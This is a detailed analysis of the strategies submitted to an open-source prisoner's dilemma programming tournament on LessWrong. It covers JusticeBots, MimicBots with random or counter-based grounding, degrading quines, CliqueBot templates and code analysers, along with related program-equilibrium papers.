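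Before the deadline, So8res had given a stricter rule. He advised passing up the extra points from exploiting CooperateBots if you expected to meet more JusticeBots than CooperateBots. He had in mind a program that exploits JusticeBots, but for such a program, half as many JusticeBots as CooperateBots is enough. His rule is correct for a program that cooperates with JusticeBots, since mutual cooperation is worth only 1 point more than mutual defection. nshepperd faced this second case when writing entry P. An early design exploited CooperateBots, but nshepperd removed that feature because it would have made JusticeBots defect, and regretted removing it after seeing three CooperateBots in the results.

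Whether the regret was justified depends on how many testers there were, which can be roughly estimated from the scores. Excluding the three CooperateBots, the three random programs that took the top places, and S and K themselves leaves 13 programs. The mean scores over a hundred runs imply how many of those 13 cooperated with each kind of opponent, assuming that S and K played as they did in the official run.

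| Opponent | How it plays | Average number of the 13 that cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| H, I and J | Always cooperates | 8.8 |
| S | Cooperates only with CooperateBots | 5.8 |
| K | Always defects | 3.9 |

S got about two more opponents to cooperate than K did, which gained it 3.9 points, but it gave up 3 points to do so. The net gain of 0.9 points accounts for its entire lead over K in the repetition.

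S probably won over somewhat more than two testers, because two is the net gain. T cooperated with K in the official run but timed out against S, which would lower the net gain by one if the same thing happened in the repeated runs. A reversed JusticeBot would lower it by one more. However, no more than about six of the 13 cooperated with S at all, and some may have done so for unrelated reasons. The most likely number is therefore three or four, though this is inferred from averages, not counted from the programs. It fits a remark by BloodyShrimp, whose entry N also benefited from programs that ran simple tests like the one in the example entry. BloodyShrimp had expected to meet some of these but was surprised by how many there were.

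With three or four testers and three CooperateBots, nshepperd's decision would have made very little difference either way.

### Stalling

The nine-second wait was aimed at opponents that ran S more than once. It didn't stop S from getting the JusticeBots to cooperate, because S answered a CooperateBot immediately and so a JusticeBot's test finished quickly.

T ran out of time against S because it began by running S twice against a disguised DefectBot. The stalling probably lowered T's score by a point without lowering S's. Quinn wondered afterwards whether it had backfired, since T had cooperated with K, which defected against everybody, and might have cooperated with S too if it had finished. But HonoreDB's description of T suggests that it would have defected. S would have defected in both tests and again when T simulated how S treated it, and T would have copied that last move.

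S also contained a condition involving the clock that could never be true in a normal run. Quinn explained that it was meant to detect simulations, though it was unlikely to work. Quinn had heard at a meetup that entrants might delete the waiting instructions from an opponent's code before running it. If the clock has barely moved when a program should have waited nine seconds, someone has tampered with the program. Nobody in the tournament had deleted waiting instructions in this way.

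Another reader, fractalman, had thought of Hawkbot, a program that would wait 9.999 seconds and then defect against everyone. He expected it to do extremely well, but he had misread the payoffs for a time-out. Waiting would also gain Hawkbot nothing against the several entries that ran their simulations with a timer so that they could stop and defect. It would also do worse than S against a JusticeBot, which would probably run out of time during its only test, leaving Hawkbot with 1 point where S got 3.

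### Entry O and the second test

caa's entry O, which came eighth in the repetition, tested opponents against both a CooperateBot and a DefectBot. BloodyShrimp, whose N had ended up in mutual defection with it, described its rule as "very confused". If the opponent cooperated with CooperateBot, O made whatever move the opponent made against DefectBot.

This looks backwards. O cooperates with an opponent that cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot, though such an opponent is probably a CooperateBot itself and O could have exploited it safely. It defects against an opponent that cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, which seems to be a sensible response to how others behave.

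Against a JusticeBot, however, the rule works very well. O cooperates with CooperateBots, so it passes the JusticeBot's test. The JusticeBot defects against DefectBot, so O defects against the JusticeBot and gets 3 points. The one-line program above that copies its opponent's move against DefectBot uses the same trick, and Quinn's policy has the same effect. It is unclear whether caa intended this.

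BloodyShrimp's criticism is fair for opponents like N that simulate how O will treat them. Their simulations show that O will defect, so they defect too, and both sides get 1 point when they could have had 2. But S had the same problem and still averaged six points more than O, so the rule BloodyShrimp criticised can't explain that gap by itself. The rest probably comes from how O treated opponents that failed its first test, or from how they treated it.

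### What a third party can reveal

A JusticeBot checks how its opponent plays against CooperateBot and predicts that the opponent will treat the JusticeBot the same way. This prediction is reliable if the opponent always makes the same move, but it can fail if the opponent distinguishes between the two programs. CooperateBot is an unusually bad stand-in because it is so easy to exploit. Some programs defect against it for that reason, while others cooperate with it to appear cooperative to programs that run this test.

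Testing against a DefectBot as well narrows things down, but not enough:

| Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Programs that behave this way |
|---|---|---|
| C | C | CooperateBot |
| C | D | JusticeBot, S |
| D | C | Reversed JusticeBot |
| D | D | DefectBot, K, T |

A JusticeBot and S respond the same way to both tests, but a tester that then cooperates gets 2 points against the JusticeBot and 0 against S. The programs in the last row can differ too. selbram designed K to defect against CooperateBots and cooperate with programs that simulated their opponents properly, so a program that failed a test against CooperateBot might still cooperate with others.

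Testing an opponent against DefectBot gives better evidence than testing it against CooperateBot, but only about whether the opponent is safe to exploit. fractalman had planned to run opponents against about five variants of DefectBot and to defect against most of those that cooperated with any of them. He thought it nearly useless to know whether an opponent cooperated with CooperateBot, given who was likely to enter a LessWrong contest. Entrants had a reason to make their programs cooperate with CooperateBots when tested, since this got JusticeBots to cooperate with them. Cooperating with DefectBots mostly encourages others to defect, so a program that does it is likely to be safe to exploit. The test doesn't show which of the remaining opponents would return cooperation.

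Testing against more samples would make deception harder but not impossible, because an opponent could cooperate with every sample and still defect against the tester. Zvi similarly argued that if programs can easily signal by cooperating with CooperateBots, a sensible opponent should account for this by testing them on something less trivial. The most informative sample would be the tester's own code, but using it requires a quine and risks the endless loop that a JusticeBot avoids.

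## Programs that simulated the opponent playing against themselves

A program can find out how an opponent will treat it by reproducing its own source code with a quine and running the opponent on that code. It then copies the opponent's move. An opponent can exploit a JusticeBot by cooperating with CooperateBot and defecting against everyone else, but this doesn't work against a program that copies its move. The opponent gets 2 points if it cooperates with that program and 1 if it defects.

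When two such programs play each other, neither can finish its simulation. Program X runs Y on X's code, that copy of Y runs X on Y's code, that copy of X runs Y again, and so on. Each copy needs the next copy's answer before it can give its own. After 10 seconds both programs have failed to move and both score 0. Two DefectBots would score more.

One commenter in the announcement thread suggested repeatedly running the opponent on one's own code for 9.5 seconds, counting the answers and returning the more common one. That would work quite well against random opponents, which can mislead a single simulation. But the proposed program checked the time only between simulations, so if two such programs played each other, neither would finish its first simulation.

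### Timers and threads

An entrant could at least avoid scoring 0 by running the simulation in a separate thread and killing the thread if it took too long. Sniffnoy, who read the entries after the contest, found threads in entries K (selbram), N (BloodyShrimp), P (nshepperd) and R (So8res). Racket had no ready-made function for running code with a time limit, so nshepperd wrote one.

The program still has to make a move when the timer runs out. Defecting is safe, because it earns 1 point against an opponent that defects or times out. Cooperating would reward stalling. Entry S (Quinn), which waited nine seconds, would have earned 3 points against any program that gave up sooner and cooperated. So8res called it "suicide" to cooperate with an opponent that seemed about to time out.

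Two mimics with timers still don't cooperate. If both have the same time limit, the outermost timer starts first, so it runs out before any of the inner copies reaches a decision. Both programs then defect and get 1 point each.

A timer also can't protect a program from everything that simulated code might do. nshepperd noticed afterwards that eval, as Mennen ran it, used the definitions of the surrounding Racket session. An entry could have redefined a basic word such as `if` for any program that simulated it, perhaps forcing that program to cooperate. Nobody tried this. The thorough defence is to write one's own interpreter for the opponent's code, which controls everything the simulated program can see. A commenter in *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results* had expected more entrants to do this, but admitted that it takes a lot of programming time. nshepperd's P supplied its own version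 of eval, and crashed whenever it simulated a program that contained `(eval x)`.

Two mimics can cooperate only if the chain of simulations ends in cooperation. Forum members solipsist and So8res posted different ways to arrange this.

### Stopping at random

solipsist's program, MimicBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε. The rest of the time it does whatever the opponent does to it:

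```
def mimic_bot(opponent):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return C
    return run(opponent, my_own_source())
```

Here `random()` returns a number between 0 and 1. When two MimicBots meet, each program in the chain of simulations has a probability ε of cooperating without simulating its opponent, so the chain contains 1/ε programs on average. The last program cooperates and each program above it copies the move it simulated, so two MimicBots always cooperate, however long the chain is.

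One reader thought solipsist had meant to write that MimicBot defects with probability ε. That rule would also have ended the chain of simulations, but the last simulation would have defected and each one above it would have copied that move, so two MimicBots would always have defected.

Suppose an opponent cooperates with MimicBot with probability q. It receives exactly the same text in the simulation and in the real round, so q is the same in both unless the opponent can detect the simulation some other way, for example from the clock. MimicBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. The opponent gets 1 point when it defects and 2 when MimicBot cooperates, which gives

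opponent's expected score = 1 + 2ε + q(1 − 2ε).

This rises with q as long as ε is below 1/2, so the best reply is to cooperate every time. At exactly 1/2 the opponent gets 2 points whatever it does. With ε = 0.1 the results are:

| Opponent's probability of cooperating | MimicBot's probability of cooperating | Opponent's score | MimicBot's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.6 | 1.45 |
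| 0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

At this ε, a game between two MimicBots involves a chain of ten programs on average, and only about one chain in 200 is longer than 50. A smaller ε gives defectors fewer points but makes the chains longer. With ε = 0.01, a DefectBot gets 1.02 points and the average chain is 100 programs long.

The limit of 1/2 on ε comes from the tournament's payoffs. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld describes a game in which each player either takes $1 or gives the other player $3. In that game, always cooperating with MimicBot earns $3 and always defecting earns 1 + 3ε dollars, so the limit is 2/3.

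One reply to solipsist recommended at least two levels of simulation before the program could stop at random. The program in the real round would then never cooperate outright, so a DefectBot would gain nothing from it. Another commenter noted that MimicBot and a test that exploits CooperateBots interfere with each other when combined. If a program runs its opponent on an exact copy of itself, that copy will sometimes cooperate unconditionally. The opponent's test may then misclassify the copy as a CooperateBot, causing the opponent to defect.

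### The published version and later results

solipsist asked whether there was any literature on such a program. The answer was that, as far as the replier knew, work on program equilibrium had not dealt with random strategies. Caspar Oesterheld later published the same algorithm in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) under the name ε-grounded FairBot. (The original FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and doesn't run it.) Oesterheld's paper cites an earlier version by Jessica Taylor, called NicerBot, which consults an idealised oracle about the opponent's probability of cooperating. A note later added under solipsist's comment says that the comment seems to be older than all of these.

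*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) restates the result that if both players submit ε-grounded FairBot, they are in a Nash equilibrium and both cooperate. This is an equilibrium because, by the formula above, no opponent can average more than 2 points against the program when ε is below 1/2, and a second copy of the program already gets 2.

CliqueBots have a cooperative equilibrium too, but it breaks very easily. Oesterheld points out to Filan that one player might write "if equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other "if different, defect, else cooperate", and the two programs would defect against each other because their code differs. Such differences in wording don't affect a program that only runs its opponent and uses the result.

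In the 2018 paper, Oesterheld compares ε-grounded FairBot to Tit for Tat, the winner of Axelrod's tournaments. A chain of simulations resembles a repeated game in which the deepest program makes the opening move, each program above it responds to the one below, and the real round is the last turn. Oesterheld used this resemblance to turn other strategies for repeated games into programs for one-shot games. He proved that the programs inherit properties of the strategies and therefore draw the same responses from opponents.

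The strategies have to be simple because each program in the chain sees only one earlier move. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) asked in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* how much more simulation could achieve, particularly with three or more players. If each program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. With ε = 0.1, that is 1.8 new simulations each, or an average of about 357 simulations ten levels down. Simulations would multiply in the same way in a two-player game if MimicBot met an opponent that ran it twice at every level to check for randomness.

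Simulating one randomly chosen player avoids this explosion, but sometimes gives too little information. In one example, two players can each give everyone 3 points or take 8 for themselves, and a third player can punish either of them. If the third player's program simulates one of them and that player defects, the result doesn't show whether the player started it or was retaliating against the other, so the program can't determine which one to punish.

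In the 2024 paper's solution, each program randomly picks how many earlier turns there have been. It then simulates all the players at those turns, and controls the random numbers they receive so that each simulated program starts from an earlier turn. If the programs share a source of random numbers, they can support any achievable outcome in which every player gets more than the others could limit that player to. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, simulation can't support every outcome that programs can support by comparing each other's text.

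That negative result wouldn't have mattered in Mennen's tournament, because it doesn't apply when each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts for each player's move, as in Mennen's payoffs. Run time was a more practical problem. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post that includes a short Python version of ε-grounded FairBot, lists potentially long run times among the program's weaknesses.

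### Counting down to CooperateBot

So8res ended the chain with a counter instead of a random number. He called CooperateBot a Rank 0 MimicBot. A Rank 1 MimicBot runs its opponent against Rank 0 and copies the answer, which makes it a JusticeBot. A Rank 2 MimicBot runs its opponent against Rank 1, and so on. Writing M₃ for the Rank 3 program and X(Y) for the move X makes when it receives Y's code, the rule is

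M₀(X) = C, and Mₙ(X) = X(Mₙ₋₁) for every higher rank.

When Rank 3 meets Rank 5, its move works out as follows:

M₃(M₅) = M₅(M₂) = M₂(M₄) = M₄(M₁) = M₁(M₃) = M₃(M₀) = M₀(M₂) = C.

Rank 3 runs Rank 5 against Rank 2. That copy of Rank 5 runs Rank 2 against Rank 4, and the chain continues until it reaches CooperateBot, which plays C, so Rank 3 plays C. Rank 5 needs one more simulation to choose its move and also plays C. Any two MimicBots cooperate this way, whatever their ranks.

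So8res stressed that ending in cooperation is different from simply cooperating. If the opponent sees the hundredth copy cooperate and defects against it, the ninety-ninth copy defects too, and so does each copy above it, up to the program in the real round.

An opponent can exploit a Rank N MimicBot only by cooperating with Rank N − 1 and defecting against Rank N. For example, an author who guesses that N is 10 could write a program that cooperates with ranks 0 to 9 and defects against ranks 10 and above.

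| Actual rank | MimicBot's move | Exploiter's move | Exploiter's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or lower | C | C | 2 |
| 10 | C | D | 3 |
| 11 or higher | D | D | 1 |

The exploiter gains only by guessing exactly right, since a guess that is too high leads to mutual cooperation and one that is too low leads to mutual defection. One reader pointed out that leaving the counter visible doesn't help the exploiter. A counter of 9 could mean that the opponent is facing a Rank 9 program in a real round or that it is inside a Rank 10 program's simulation, so the opponent has to respond the same way in both.

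This protects a group even better than So8res argued. Suppose the group's members spread themselves evenly over a range of consecutive ranks. An outsider who cooperates with one rank loses 1 point in the game against that rank but gains 2 in the game against the next rank up. Cooperating therefore raises the outsider's total with every rank except the highest, which has no rank above it. The outsider does best by defecting against only the highest rank, and this earns just 1 point more over the whole group than cooperating with everyone.

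One weakness in the argument is that the opponent never plays against the MimicBot's actual code in the simulation. PrudentBot, for instance, defects against every level of MimicBot, because it defects against CooperateBot and that defection carries up through each level. One commenter thought "higher-order justicebot" would be a better name for these programs. solipsist's version runs the opponent against the version's own source code, so its result depends on how the opponent treats that exact program.

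### The degrading quine

A Rank 7 program has to produce the code of a Rank 6 program, so an ordinary quine won't work. So8res explained how to write what he called a degrading quine, which makes a copy of itself with a lower counter.

The program contains a template of its own code. In the template, So8res put odd negative numbers in the places that had to change, such as −1 for the counter and −3 for the template itself. A function walks through the template and fills in these holes:

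```
template:        (counter -1)   (template -3)
Rank 7 program:  (counter  7)   (template '...)
copy it makes:   (counter  6)   (template '...)
```

The function must not contain −1 or −3, or it would overwrite its own instructions when copying them. It therefore adds 1 to each negative number and checks the result. A result of 0 means it has found the counter's hole, and −2 means it has found the template's. Since 0 and −2 are even, the function never treats them as holes. When the counter reaches zero, the copying stops and the program supplies a CooperateBot.

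So8res also suggested a timed version, which passes down its starting time instead of a counter and substitutes a CooperateBot after a set time. Unlike an ordinary timer, this ends the simulations with cooperation before the outermost program times out.

### A public call for MimicBots

So8res posted all this before the deadline and asked other entrants to join him. He argued that if many of them submitted MimicBots of different ranks, the bots would cooperate with each other and nobody could exploit the group as a whole.

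He recommended a rank of 3 or more. A Rank 3 program runs its opponent against Rank 2, so an opponent could have special cases for defecting against CooperateBot and JusticeBot and still pass the test. He expected some entrants to do this because wubbles had announced a JusticeBot. He preferred much higher ranks, since some programs might need several levels of simulation to recognise a MimicBot. Because people are bad at picking random numbers, he suggested that the program could choose its own rank at random, with `(+ 3 (random 1000))`.

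That last suggestion created a new weakness. The submitted program would contain the instruction for choosing a random number, while its copies would contain only the number. An opponent could use this difference to cooperate with the copies and defect against the original, without guessing the rank.

One reader was annoyed that So8res had given away key insights for free, and expected "a more homogenous, less interesting field" as a result. The reader doubted that So8res had a clever way to exploit everyone who took his advice, and asked people to keep their remaining ideas to themselves until the contest was over.

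So8res replied that Mennen had encouraged entrants to discuss how to achieve mutual cooperation. So8res had considered keeping quiet, but decided that no program could be best against every set of opponents and that whoever best guessed what the others would submit would win. The critic agreed but would have preferred the entries to come from everyone's separate ideas.

Besides P, five of the 21 entries contained, or seem to have contained, some form of MimicBot, and they differed greatly.

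### What the entrants submitted

F (Billy) was called Mimic--. In many programming languages, putting "--" after a variable subtracts one from it, so the name suggests a MimicBot with So8res's counter. Sniffnoy's notes don't list F among the programs that used threads, so it probably had no timer. It scored 27 points in the official run. In the hundred-run repetition, it averaged 29.62 points and came ninth.

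T (HonoreDB) was originally more ambitious, but it had portability bugs, and HonoreDB hurriedly cut it down to a MimicBot that first ran the double test against a disguised DefectBot. There was no time to add what HonoreDB called the obvious safeguards, and T ran out of time against S. Defecting against the CooperateBots gained T 3 points in total but made it fail every JusticeBot's test. T scored 23, ahead of only one other entry, and averaged 26.43.

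K was a MimicBot with an extra check. HonoreDB guessed that K cooperated only with programs that could produce a perfect copy of themselves, and selbram confirmed that K checked for proper quining. According to HonoreDB, a submitted program's first copy typically works the same way as the original but isn't written identically, and later copies are identical to one another. When T simulated K, it gave K a copy that passed the check, so K cooperated in the simulation and T cooperated in the real round. K defected in the real round because it received the original T, which failed the check.

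The check was mainly meant to make K defect against CooperateBots, random programs and others that didn't meaningfully simulate their opponents. selbram had expected many more MimicBots and a lot of mutual cooperation, but K defected against all 20 opponents. If the check required an exact copy, K would also have rejected any program that followed So8res's instructions, because a degrading quine changes its counter in each copy. K included a random event with a probability of one in a hundred, which suggests that selbram had followed solipsist's design, with ε = 0.01.

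K still did very well, with 34 points in the official run and an average of 36.15 over the hundred repetitions selbram ran, second only to S. The code and raw results were posted for others to check. The trick that worked on T was worth only 2 points, so it explains little of K's success.

N was the most successful of the five at doing what its author, BloodyShrimp, intended, though not against the opponents BloodyShrimp had in mind. BloodyShrimp expected some cautious entrants to choose a random rank in the original program and leave the instructions for choosing it out of the copies. The original would then be longer than the copies, which would all be the same length. N recorded its opponent's size and checked whether the size changed at the next level. N defected if it did, and otherwise played as a MimicBot of low rank.

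A MimicBot with a random rank would run N against a copy of itself. N would find no change in size between that copy and the next one, so it would cooperate, and the MimicBot would cooperate too. But in the real round, N would compare the original with its shorter copy, find a change in size, and defect. A MimicBot with a fixed rank would normally get N's cooperation, because a counter that goes from 7 to 6 leaves the length the same. BloodyShrimp had thought of the trick early on, but judged it worth using only after So8res posted his instructions.

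N exploited simple testers instead. BloodyShrimp credited the size check for many of these successes. The check would catch a JusticeBot, for example. A JusticeBot runs N against CooperateBot, sees N cooperate, and so cooperates with N. When N simulates the JusticeBot, the next program to appear is CooperateBot, which has a different size, so N defects and gets 3 points. BloodyShrimp admitted that the check also caused some of N's mutual defections. Only one opponent, a random one, defected while N cooperated. Given this, N's cooperation with the three CooperateBots and its official score of 34, it can have exploited at most six opponents. It averaged 34.37 and came fourth in the repetition.

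R was So8res's entry, NateBot. It was one of the four longest programs and used threads and variables that changed as it ran. One commenter thought it was mostly aimed at special cases that never came up. BloodyShrimp had suspected So8res of planting subtle weaknesses in the public design so that he could exploit them, but R's results don't look like those of a program that did. It scored 33 in the official run and averaged 32.93, which put it fifth, slightly ahead of the two fair coins.

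### Whether they had prepared for each other

In *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, Zvi suggested that this happened because most people had found the problem too hard and submitted something simple, while the few who made a serious attempt had focused on outwitting each other and given too little thought to the simple programs. He singled out So8res, whose long strategic analysis he considered completely wrong in exactly this way.

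An entrant replied that this was mostly accurate, but that the serious entrants had known there would be simple programs and had just expected fewer. Some had deliberately passed up easy points against simple opponents because taking them would have spoiled their chances with complex ones. The entrant also thought that programming errors had mattered little, apart from the failure of P.

The programmers' accounts support the explanation. selbram expected more MimicBots, BloodyShrimp designed N's main trick for a kind of MimicBot that hardly appeared, and nshepperd wrote P to get cooperation from the programs So8res had proposed.

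The payoffs show how much this mattered. A perfect mimic always ends up in mutual cooperation or mutual defection with an opponent that doesn't randomise, so it gets 2 points from an opponent that cooperates and 1 from one that defects. Against random opponents the same is true on average. Over 20 games, then,

mimic's expected score = 20 + (opponents who cooperate).

On average, 13 opponents cooperated with a CooperateBot. A mimic that got the same number to cooperate would have averaged 33 points, almost exactly R's average. This suggests that R could have earned its score without any mistake in its code, though it doesn't prove that R was a perfect mimic. To match S's average of 37, a mimic would have needed 17 opponents to cooperate, and the field didn't contain that many programs that would cooperate in return.

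But two of the serious entries also defected against others that might have cooperated, K because it checked for exact copies and N because it checked for changes in size. If all five had cooperated with one another, each could have gained up to 4 points compared with mutual defection, about the gap between S and R in the repetition. So8res's plan needed entrants to submit compatible programs without adding tricks of their own, but the people able to write a degrading quine were also the most likely to add one.

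Zvi thought that someone who had predicted the other entries better would have won easily. He proposed a program that would defect against any program that ignored its code, and do something hard to exploit, probably with some randomness, against the rest. K, which selbram had designed to do something like the first half of this plan, beat every other entry except S in the repetition. But "easily" seems too strong, because Zvi's program would have lost the cooperation of the JusticeBots by defecting against the three CooperateBots, which is why K finished behind S.

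## Programs that read the opponent's text

A program can also choose its move by inspecting its opponent's code without running it. Reading takes almost no time and can't set off an endless chain of simulations. The simplest such program is CliqueBot, which cooperates only with code identical to its own.

### Cooperating only with identical code

Suppose two people write these programs, where `my-code` stands for a quine that reproduces the program's own text:

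```
(lambda (x) (if (equal? x my-code) 'C 'D))
(lambda (y) (if (equal? y my-code) 'C 'D))
```

The two programs follow the same rule and differ only in the name of their input variable, which is x in the first and y in the second. Each defects because the other's text does not match its own.

*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, traces the idea to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988, who proposed it independently. Howard wrote his program in BASIC and McAfee expressed his as a formula in the theory of computable functions, so these first two CliqueBots would have defected against each other. In 1987 Binmore also considered players that exchange their programs, but he thought that cooperating would still be irrational. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz reproduced the CliqueBot result and described it as a program equilibrium. A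 LessWrong member emailed him an invitation to Mennen's contest.

LaVictoire and colleagues compare a population of CliqueBots to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. As a fix, they consider giving each program a list of other programs it accepts, but they call this brittle because two programs can cooperate only if their programmers anticipated each other. The list also has to describe its members by some pattern, since two programs can't quote each other in full without each being longer than the other.

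A commenter on Mennen's announcement suggested making the comparison ignore variable names and other differences that don't affect what a program does. No program can recognise every such difference, as the commenter knew, but variable names are easy to handle. Another commenter mentioned a notation that replaces variable names with numbers, which would make the two programs above identical.

### Wrappers, templates and passwords

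The forum member ThrustVectoring proposed a looser test, using CliqueBot (also called "AbsolutismBot") as a wrapper around other strategies. A program would cooperate if the first 117 characters of its opponent's code matched its own. Otherwise it would run whatever strategy its author preferred. ThrustVectoring thought this would improve any entry. Someone replied that it could make an entry worse, because without the wrapper the entry might have exploited another program that used it and scored 3 points instead of 2.

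A more serious objection was that a program could start with the right characters and then escape from what they said. The commenter who raised it gave an example from the language C, where a program can redefine TRUE to mean FALSE. A fake is also easy to write in Scheme, because a function returns the value of its last expression:

```
honest: (lambda (x) (if (same-opening? x) 'C (my-strategy x)))
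fake:   (lambda (x) (if (same-opening? x) 'C 'D) 'D)
```

Here `same-opening?` stands for the code that compares the openings. The two programs are the same as far as `'C`. The fake then completes the test, discards the result and returns D.

Another commenter posted a Scheme template for a clique, and a streamlined version followed. It avoids this problem by checking the whole program. In outline, the template looks like this:

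```
(let ((template '2))
  (lambda (opponent)
    (if (matches? opponent template) 'C 0)))
```

The 2 and the 0 mark holes in the template. Each member replaces the 2 with a copy of the template, and `matches?`, which stands for the comparing code, accepts only an exact copy there. Each member replaces the 0 with any strategy it likes for playing against outsiders. Everything else must match the template. A program that passes the check therefore contains the check itself, and returns C to any other program that passes. The fake above would fail because of the extra `'D` at the end.

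A saboteur could still fill the last hole with code that doesn't compile, so that the program failed in every game. Under Mennen's payoffs, the broken program would get 2 points against each member, as an honest program would, but the member would get 0 instead of 2. The saboteur would give up the points an honest program would get for defecting against outsiders.

The first version of the template also read the clock when it started. A reader pointed out that this served no purpose. The template's author ran a test, found no measurable difference, and left the line in because the code was already public. Members who had copied the old version would not have recognised the new one.

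The simplest suggestion was to use a password, cooperating if the opponent's code contains the integer 1415926535, the first ten digits of pi after the 3. But anyone can submit a program that includes the number and defects. If five programs follow the rule and a sixth includes the number but always defects, each of the five gets 8 points from the games among these six, and the sixth gets 15. If all six followed the rule, each would get 10.

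| Test for membership | What members can change | Can a defector pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical code | Nothing | No |
| Same first 117 characters | Everything after them | Yes |
| Scheme template | Their strategy against outsiders | No, but a program that crashes can |
| Shared number | Everything else | Yes |

Imitating a CliqueBot's behaviour doesn't help against the strict tests. In another forum discussion someone proposed DuncanBot, which runs its opponent's code whenever that code differs from its own, expecting that any CliqueBot would treat it as a member. But a CliqueBot compares the two programs' texts and defects because they differ. DuncanBot runs the CliqueBot's code, which matches the CliqueBot's text to its own, so DuncanBot cooperates.

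### Why no large clique formed

One reader suspected before the deadline that a group of people who agreed to submit nearly identical CliqueBots would win the contest. Another expected several such programs to tie for first place.

The rules made a clique hard to arrange. Mennen allowed one entry per person, so a clique needed recruits. A commenter posted a template but withdrew it after being told that copying it would break this rule. The ban on copying ruled out the two tests that a defector can't pass. Entrants could still use a shared number, since they were allowed to describe how their programs behaved, but nobody could trust a number. So8res got round the ban by proposing a group of MimicBots with compatible behaviour instead of common code.

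A clique would also have been a poor way to win the prize. Five programs that would otherwise have defected against one another would each gain 4 points by cooperating. They would move ahead of similar programs outside the clique, but their ranking within the clique would still depend on their games against outsiders. ThrustVectoring acknowledged this when proposing the wrapper.

A clique that wanted first place would need all its members to sacrifice themselves to one designated player, as another commenter put it. If four helpers cooperate with a fifth program that defects against them, that program gains 8 points compared with mutual defection. An entry that would otherwise have scored 33 would finish on 41, ahead of the winner, Q (Margaret Sy), which scored 39. Few people would give up their own chances to help a stranger, but one person with five entries could easily have used this plan.

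After the contest, Kawoomba imagined a "Collaborateurbot" that would time out against everyone except the program it was secretly helping. Someone replied that this was probably why the rules forbade multiple entries, and Kawoomba joked about having to tell his grandmother she couldn't enter. The bot would not have needed to time out, since defecting would have hurt its opponents just as much.

BloodyShrimp's entry N contained code for recognising itself, but the code had no effect because no program played against itself. When participants discussed reusing the old entries in a second contest, BloodyShrimp told future entrants to put the token "LightninRoy" in their source code. N presumably cooperates with any program that contains the token. If so, an entrant in such a contest could have included it, defected and scored 3 points against N.

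### Code written to be read

One competitor asked the others to make their willingness to cooperate easy to see. His program would look for a condition followed directly by `'C`, near the top of the opponent's code:

```
(if <condition> 'C ...)
```

If it found one, it might cooperate, depending on the condition. Otherwise it would defect. When asked why `'C` had to come first, he admitted that the choice was arbitrary. The cooperation had to be easy for other programs to verify, and the more code an entrant put in front of it, the harder that became.

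The condition itself could be misleading. Another participant revealed how he had planned to get past this check:

```
(lambda (x)
  (let ([eq? (lambda (left right) #f)])
    (if (eq? 1 1)
        'C
        ...)))
```

The program never reaches `'C` because its second line redefines `eq?` to always return false. The test `(eq? 1 1)` therefore fails, even though it looks like a check that 1 equals 1.

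The trick would have failed, because the competitor's first attempt at an analyser began by expanding the program into Scheme's most basic forms. This expansion tracks where each name was defined, so the analyser would have detected that `eq?` no longer had its usual meaning. It also turns the different kinds of conditional into plain `if` expressions, which makes the first one easy to find. The analyser then had to determine whether the condition was true, which the competitor found hardly easier than determining whether the whole program returned C or D. He concluded that solipsist's MimicBot was a better idea.

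Sniffnoy, who was also writing an analyser, announced that it would defect against any program that redefined Scheme's syntax. None of the entries redefined it, but Sniffnoy never submitted anything and didn't know whether the threat had made any difference.

### Searching for words

Searching for particular words is easier than analysing code. One commenter proposed TabooBot, which defects if the opponent's code contains a D and cooperates otherwise. Two TabooBots would defect against each other unless they were written to return D without containing the letter in their code.

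A reply described IncrediblyInnocentBot, which contains no D but can still defect. It runs its opponent against a few simple programs until the opponent returns something other than C. It then remembers that symbol and returns it in the real round. The reply claimed that a Scheme program can get the symbol D only by including it or taking it from the opponent. In fact there is an easier way, since Scheme can build a symbol from a character's number:

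```
(string->symbol (string (integer->char 68)))
```

This produces D without using the letter.

In the actual contest, entry U (SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot) searched its opponents' code for certain words. hylleddin explained part of its rule in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*. U cooperated with K (selbram) because K's code contained the word "quine", and would have cooperated with a DefectBot because its code contained none of the words "quine", "eval" and "thread". This suggests that U treated "quine" as a sign of a sophisticated partner and treated programs that ran their opponents' code without a quine as suspect.

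The word "quine" doesn't reliably show whether a program is a quine or a DefectBot. A quine doesn't have to contain the word, and `(lambda (quine) 'D)` is a DefectBot that does. But a DefectBot didn't need to include the word to get U to cooperate, because U cooperated with programs that contained none of the words it searched for. U came last in both the official run and the hundred-run repetition. A program that always defected could not have scored lower than U did in the official run.

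Reading the text worked better as an addition to simulation, as in N's check for changes in its opponent's size.

### Measuring an opponent's dependence

Sniffnoy's unfinished analyser was the most ambitious attempt to understand an opponent's code. It was meant to calculate the probability that its own code could affect the opponent's move, and to cooperate if that probability was at least one half, the break-even point under Mennen's payoffs.

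Suppose the analyser came to this part of a MimicBot:

```
(if (= (random 100) 0)
    'C
    ((eval opponent) self))
```

The first branch runs one time in a hundred and always returns C. The second runs the other 99 times, and its result depends on the analyser. The probability that the move depends on the analyser is therefore 0.99, so the analyser cooperates. Against a CooperateBot, a DefectBot or a coin-flipper, that probability is 0, so the analyser defects.

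To avoid being misled by conditions that are never true, the analyser had to do more than read. It was supposed to turn the opponent's program into a different program that followed both branches of a random choice and kept track of their probabilities, and then run that. This breaks down when a program changes the value of a variable, as in this version:

```
(if (= (random 100) 0)
    (set! result 'C)
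    (set! result ((eval opponent) self)))
```

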